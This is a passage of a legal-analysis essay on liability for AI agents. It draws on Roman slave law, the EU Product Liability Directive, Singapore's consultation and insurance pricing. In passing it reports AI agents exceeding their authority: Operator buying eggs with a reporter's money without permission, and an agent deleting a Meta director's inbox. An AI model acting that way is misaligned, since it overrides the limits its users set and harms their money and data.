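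Shared defects are harder to cover than independent failures. If 1,000 agents fail independently, each with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a €100,000 loss, about ten will fail in a typical year, and premiums of €1,000 per agent will cover the €1 million total. If all 1,000 run on the same underlying model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a defect makes them all fail together, the average loss is still €1 million a year, but a failure causes €100 million in losses at once. A fund of €20,000 for each agent would cover €20 million of that and leave €80 million unpaid. Pooling the 1,000 funds would not help, because they would all be empty at the same time.

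The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, but according to Zucca it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules. Zucca compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who lose money once the layer that absorbs the first losses is used up, except that the victims could not price the risk. Lenders must keep at least 5 per cent of a securitisation's risk, which would be €4 million of the unpaid €80 million here. Zucca argues that the developer should instead bear nearly all of what deployers cannot pay, or the full harm of €100 million if nobody can observe its safety work. Zucca acknowledges that the 5 per cent rule has a different purpose, so the comparison shows only how far the proposal is from current practice.

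Capital requirements borrowed from insurance would not necessarily help. Under the 99.5 per cent rule, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. A shared defect with a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing in a given year is rarer than that, so the rule would require no capital for it. A developer that spent heavily to reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent would therefore get no reduction in its capital requirement.

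Zucca proposes three remedies:

- courts or legislators should add together the liability of entities under common control;
- developers should be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it;
- regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

Common-control liability would solve the ten-agent problem, because the victim could reach the whole €200,000. It would help little with the shared defect, because the 1,000 agents may have 1,000 unrelated owners. Victims of that defect would have to rely mainly on developer liability, and courts would have to distinguish a defect in the model from a deployer's bad choices, which will often be difficult.

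### What the European Union considered and adopted

European institutions have considered all of these arrangements except the spending limit. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, best known for the idea of electronic persons, asked the Commission to study options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners or users who paid into a fund. Parliament did not want the law to reduce compensation for personal injury merely because a robot had caused it. It also said that a human had to be responsible for the time being.

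The expert group, whose sixteen members included Pagallo, rejected personhood two years later. It considered what would happen if a self-driving car were itself liable for accidents. If the car had too little money, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from it, which the group called "piercing the electronic veil". If the car had enough to pay what victims already receive, its personhood would be a formality. A digital peculium for accidents has much the same problem, because victims will look for another defendant if the fund is small, and a fund large enough to cover every loss hardly limits liability. The group preferred existing forms of liability, with compulsory insurance for some serious risks and compensation funds for damage from uninsured or unidentified technology.

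In 2020 Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons and drafted a regulation that combined insurance with caps. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses, and would have had to insure up to those amounts. If several victims' claims together exceeded the limit, each would have received a proportionate share, much as traders did under the *actio tributoria*. Five people with injury claims of €1 million each would have received €400,000 apiece.

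The law would have fixed these caps, as in the Rome Convention, so an operator could not have lowered them by splitting its business among small companies. The draft did not affect contract or product liability claims. For disasters that far exceeded the caps, the European Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds, but it opposed a publicly funded scheme at EU level.

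The Commission did not take up this plan. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove but would not have capped liability or required insurance. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The European Union did reform manufacturers' liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used only for work or any data used for work.

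Losses from a bad contract are not on that list. Under recital 24 of the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to liability under the directive. The company with 4,000 unwanted toner cartridges therefore has no claim under it, and could not have one anyway because only natural persons can claim. Consumers also have no claim under the directive when an agent merely wastes their money. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. A European consumer in that position would have to rely on contract law or some other ground.

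The directive limits which liabilities a country could cap with a digital peculium. Neither a contract nor national law may cap a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and a company that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A country could still cap what deployers owe on their agents' contracts, since the directive does not affect contractual liability.

For injuries and property damage, the directive also partly provides the developer liability that Zucca wants. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. But the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The expert group had advised against this defence, which could matter a great deal if a widely used model has a hidden flaw. The directive does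 not require manufacturers to hold capital either. If they are insolvent, member states may use compensation schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money.

### Singapore's discussion and the insurance market

Singapore is at an earlier stage. IMDA brought together more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives between March and May 2026. Most thought existing law, such as contract and negligence, could handle many cases, although victims would struggle to prove what had gone wrong. They disagreed about strict liability. It would spare victims the technical argument over fault, but some members feared it would lead to open-ended claims and careless users. They discussed several compromises, including a numerical cap. The paper makes no policy recommendations and leaves insurance and liability caps for future work.

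Insurers do not yet have a settled way to price these risks. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, James Li, an actuary at the American insurer Amerisure, argues that there is little dispute over who is responsible for an agent's actions, but that it is difficult to work out what to charge. Claims could fall under several kinds of policy. An agent that leaks its login details creates a cyber claim, while one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person creates a claim for professional error. Li also mentions an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, where it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because agents leave thin records and do not always behave the same way twice.

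Thin records weaken the case for insurance over a capped fund, because an insurer that cannot reconstruct an agent's actions will also struggle to check a deployer's precautions. Similarly, the European Parliament warned in 2020 that an insurance market with little data might charge everyone the same high premium and lead operators to choose the cheapest policy. Better logs would help, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended that producers build logging into their systems where appropriate, so that victims could prove their claims. An insurer could use the same logs to check whether the €400 precaution was switched on.

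## How far the comparison between Roman slaves and AI agents holds

The arithmetic about caps and insurance does not depend on Roman law. A legislator could work out whether a €20,000 fund makes deployers careless without knowing about the peculium. The comparison with Rome is useful only if the two situations are alike enough for the Roman rules to add something.

Heine and Quintavalla make the best case that Roman slaves and AI agents are comparable. A master who sent a slave to run a shop in another town could not supervise every sale, and had sent him largely to avoid having to. The slave's decisions affected the master's property, yet nobody could sue the slave. A company that deploys an AI agent is in the same position in each of these respects. Heine and Quintavalla argue that slaves' being human affects how masters kept control of them more than it affects this basic problem. They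 do not offer Roman law as a blueprint, partly because slaves could think and feel, and partly because slaves could do far more on their own than the AI systems of 2023.

### Beyond the peculium

Heine and Quintavalla object that Pagallo's proposal adopts only one of six remedies, and they look for modern uses for the other five.

Appointment would make the owner of an AI system liable for the tasks it is supposed to perform in the owner's business. If the system did something else, the owner would not be liable, though the producer or programmer might be. Counterparties would therefore have less protection than under Roman law. A creditor whose contract fell outside a slave's appointment could still sue the master on the peculium, whereas the modern counterparty might be left with a claim against a developer they had never dealt with.

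One proposal applies the *actio de in rem verso*, the claim for what the master gained, to people and AI systems working so closely together that nobody can tell which of them made the mistake, such as a surgeon operating with a hospital's robot. If the robot's owner benefited from the work, the owner would have to compensate the injured person and could then try to recover the money from the producer. But under the Roman action, the master was liable only up to the amount he had gained. If the hospital earned €12,000 from an operation that caused €300,000 worth of harm, a faithful copy of the action would limit compensation to €12,000. The Roman action also enforced debts from contracts and did not compensate people for injuries.

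One proposal adapts the *actio tributoria*, which divided a slave's trading stock among the creditors, to AI systems that collude. If several airlines' booking systems learned to keep fares high together, the owners who profited would pay into a pool, and a court would divide it among the customers. But the Roman pool contained only one slave's stock, and the master had to know about the trade. A pool that takes money from several companies, perhaps without their having known of the collusion, is closer to a compensation fund. These last two proposals may be good, but they are new rules with little support in the Roman precedents.

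### Ten times too much varnish

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The furniture maker needs 500 litres of varnish at €8 a litre, but the agent orders 5,000, so the bill is €40,000 instead of €4,000. No Roman text covers such a case, so the results below are inferences from the rules in Gaius and the Digest.

| Action | Facts it would require | What the company would owe the varnish seller |
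|---|---|---|
| *Actio institoria* | The company put the agent in charge of buying supplies | €40,000 |
| *Actio de peculio* | The company gave the agent a €15,000 fund but did not put it in charge of buying | €15,000 |
| *Actio de in rem verso* | The company used 500 litres and neither needed nor approved the rest | €4,000 |
| *Actio tributoria* | The company knew the agent was trading with stock now worth €30,000, and the agent also ran up a €20,000 debt to a timber merchant | €20,000 |

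The first row fits best. A business that gives an agent the job of purchasing resembles a master who appointed a manager, so under the Roman rules it would probably owe the full price. The Roman limits on an appointment mostly concerned the kind of business, as with the captain who took on marble instead of vegetables, so the company would not easily avoid liability by arguing that it never appointed the agent to buy so much varnish.

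The case would be harder if the agent's settings included a maximum quantity. The limit would be a term of the appointment, but the seller could not see it, and the rules on shop signs suggest that a master had to tell the public if he wanted to restrict dealings with his manager. The seller's knowledge might help the company more. A seller who had supplied 500 litres a month for years might have trouble claiming for 5,000, like the lender who advanced far more than a ship's repairs required. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law could produce a similar result today.

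In the third row, perhaps the most appealing compromise, the company pays for the varnish it used and lets the seller collect the rest, much as a Roman master had to let a creditor remove unwanted stucco. This works for goods that can be resold, such as sealed drums of varnish, but not for perishable goods such as fresh fish. A Roman seller who could prove that the master had appointed the slave also had no reason to accept a reduced payment like the €4,000 here.

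This is a difficulty for one of the article's main recommendations. Heine and Quintavalla want several remedies to exist side by side, with the people concerned choosing the one that suits them. Here the company would choose to pay €4,000 and the seller would choose to receive €40,000. In Rome the master's conduct determined which legal actions were available, and the creditor chose among them. A modern set of remedies would need a similar rule about who chooses and when.

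### Did the cap come first?

Heine and Quintavalla also look for guidance in the order in which the praetors introduced the actions. Gaius first lists the three actions that made the master liable for the whole debt, then those that capped his liability at the peculium and his own gain. The edict, as the Digest preserves it, follows the same sequence but puts the action on the master's order last. Most historians conclude that the capped actions were introduced later, although they disagree about which list gives the correct order.

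In 1999 the historian Luuk de Ligt argued that capped liability came before full liability. The old civil law kept a master's dealings strictly separate from his slave's, and de Ligt thought it unlikely that the praetors had gone straight from no liability to full liability. In his view, they began with a cap because they were thinking mainly of masters, and introduced full liability later, when they paid more attention to the people who traded with slaves. The conventional view is that full liability came first and the praetors added the cap once they realised that full liability was holding back business.

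Heine and Quintavalla concede that the evidence cannot settle the question. They argue that, whichever answer is right, lawmakers must decide whose risks to reduce first and can add other remedies later. But they also suggest that AI systems might start with limited liability, leaving more sophisticated rules until AI is better established. This suggestion matches de Ligt's sequence, whereas the conventional sequence would support starting with full liability.

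The order of topics in Gaius's textbook is weak evidence of dates, since he may have arranged them for teaching. Even a certain chronology would show only what the praetors did, not whether it worked well. Modern lawmakers also start from a different position. On De Ligt's account, the praetors gave traders a capped claim where they had previously had none. A seller dealing with a company's AI agent today usually has a claim for the full price, so a cap would reduce what the seller could recover.

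### What a slave had to lose

Roman remedies could influence the slave as well as the master. A slave who lost the master's money could expect punishment, while one who traded well might hope to buy his freedom with his earnings. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, cites research that treats the prospect of freedom as an incentive to work, and reports that about one slave in ten was freed every five years in the early empire. The incentive existed only because masters wrongly denied slaves their freedom, and those who were freed still owed services to their former masters.

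A slave had his own reasons to keep his peculium full, which made it safer for creditors. An AI agent with a €15,000 fund is no worse off if the money disappears. Heine and Quintavalla accept that legal remedies cannot give an AI system an incentive, but point out that these remedies can still influence producers and programmers. They can also influence deployers, who can restrict what an agent buys or stop using it. This is a good reply if deployers are fully liable, but it is less convincing if their liability is capped at the fund, because the cap gives them less reason to be careful and the agent has no such reason of its own.

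A slave was also one person, whereas a company can run a thousand copies of an agent. It can also replace the underlying model overnight, so a seller who has dealt with an agent for a year may find itself dealing with different software under the same name. The rule that let a master hand over the slave who had done wrong would not work for agents, because a company would lose nothing by handing over a copy, which would probably be of no use to the victim.

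The Roman rules on ships work much better for agents that start other agents or run as several copies, because they held a ship's operator to contracts made by a substitute captain, even if he had forbidden the substitution. The same reasoning would make a company liable for contracts made by other agents that its own agent starts. The company would be liable whichever copy placed an order, because it set the business going.

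### Fault and falling objects

A master was liable for a slave's wrongs, as opposed to contracts, only if the slave had acted intentionally or carelessly, as Cursi, a professor of Roman law, points out in the Italian article *IA* (2026). Software cannot be careless in that sense, so the comparison is harder to apply to wrongs. Heine and Quintavalla suggest looking instead for "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour". But unpredictability is a poor test, because a delivery robot that cuts the same blind corner every morning is dangerous even though it is predictable, and one that swerves unexpectedly to avoid a child may have done nothing wrong.

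Deibel notes that very early Roman law imposed liability without asking about fault, and compares the later rule on handing over a slave to compulsory insurance. An AI system's market value or financial benefits might set the limit of its insurance, as the slave's value limited the master's liability. Such insurance would avoid the question of fault but keep the mismatch Katz noticed in the Roman rule between the limit and the harm, since a cheap program can destroy an expensive database.

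Cursi rejects the comparison with slaves more fundamentally. A Roman father answered for his free son in much the same way as for his slave, because his liability rested on his power as head of the household. Modern liability does not rest on that kind of family power. Writers on AI are drawn to the slave because Roman law treated the slave as both a person and a thing, which seems to suit an intelligent machine. But that dual status does not explain the father's liability, since he was also liable for his son, who was not a thing.

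Her alternative comes from a different part of Roman law. Rome had tall apartment blocks, and objects falling from them endangered people in the street. If something thrown or poured from a building caused damage, the victim could sue the occupier without finding out who had thrown it. Another action applied to objects balanced dangerously above a street, even if nothing had fallen. People who ran ships, inns and stables were similarly liable for damage and theft by their staff. The jurists presumed that the defendant had chosen or supervised someone badly, and did not let the defendant prove otherwise.

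In the eighteenth century the French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier held that a defendant could rebut this presumption, which made liability for other people's acts depend on fault again. Cursi thinks strict liability, without any pretence of fault, would be better today. The cost could fall on whoever profits from the activity, or on whoever can bear it most cheaply because they are best placed to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it.

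This model would serve a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot much better than the peculium would. The pedestrian would not have to find out whether a sensor, the software or an operator had failed, and compensation would not be limited to the robot's fund. The evidence offered that European law is moving in this direction is mixed. The article reproduces a talk from May 2024 and relies partly on the AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn. The new Product Liability Directive supports the claim better.

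Her argument is less damaging for contracts. Appointment worked the same way when the manager was free, so full liability did not depend on a master's power over a slave. The peculium did depend on such power, since only slaves and children in their father's power had one. Her argument therefore counts against a digital peculium but leaves the comparison with appointment largely intact.

Deibel takes nearly the opposite view of the master's power, treating it as the key to the comparison. She argues that manufacturers now have most of the control over AI, which supports holding them strictly liable, and she also favours compulsory insurance. The two scholars disagree about whether the slave is a useful model but both recommend strict liability, which suggests that the case for it does not depend much on the model.

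### Whether modern law needs the precedent

In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, doubts that the Roman material adds much. He observes that legislatures can already create ring-fenced funds and limited companies, so the question is whether they should do so for AI, and he considers long-discarded slave laws a weak argument for it. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm. If legislators did create a corporate structure for an AI system, any limit on liability should be transparent and subject to the rules that apply to other companies.

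The Romans left a large collection of worked cases, which Heine and Quintavalla call a "stock of knowledge". Drafters of rules for AI agents could use these cases as a checklist of what might go wrong. But most of the problems also arise in modern agency, company and insolvency law, where courts have current rules and experience in applying them. Chesterman is right that a Roman rule carries no authority merely because it is Roman. Drafters might still borrow a particular device, such as making an owner who knows about an agent's trade share equally with the agent's other creditors.

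### The language of slavery

Chesterman objects on moral grounds that equating AI with oppressed human beings risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. This objection applies most directly to the claim that machines are next in line for emancipation after slaves and women. The liability comparison is narrower, but it can demean people in another way, by treating someone like Fortunata or Hesicus as an early piece of business software. Chesterman also reports that a digital bank in France took the name Peculium in 2017.

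In the abstract of an early paper, Pagallo himself concluded that people should use the comparison carefully, for both legal and ethical reasons. He thought Roman law was more complicated than robotics experts had made it sound, and that a comparison with human beings could distract from what was new about robots. He wanted to keep the idea of responsibility for someone else's behaviour, which modern law also recognises in forms unrelated to slavery.

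The usual defence is that borrowing a liability rule does not endorse the institution it came from. Deibel states early in her article that slavery is immoral, both in history and for the millions of people enslaved today, and that studying the jurists' reasoning does not defend it. This is a sound reply to the charge of endorsement, but it does not show that anyone needs the vocabulary of slavery. "Ring-fenced fund" describes Katz's scheme at least as well as "digital peculium" does, and a lawyer can explain appointment using the example of a free manager.

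The vocabulary of slavery could also lead people to prejudge what they owe to future AI systems, if any of those systems have interests of their own. Deibel suggests that an AI system with legal capacity might, in the far future, resemble a freed slave, with its operator or manufacturer in the position of the former master. A freed slave owed that master continuing duties, so anyone using the comparison would be assuming that the AI system owed something similar to its operator or manufacturer. Chesterman sees no evidence that any current system is conscious and opposes granting personhood now, but he accepts that if a machine did show consciousness and emotion, refusing to recognise it might repeat the exclusions of the past. A court can decide whether the furniture maker owes €40,000 for varnish without resolving these questions.
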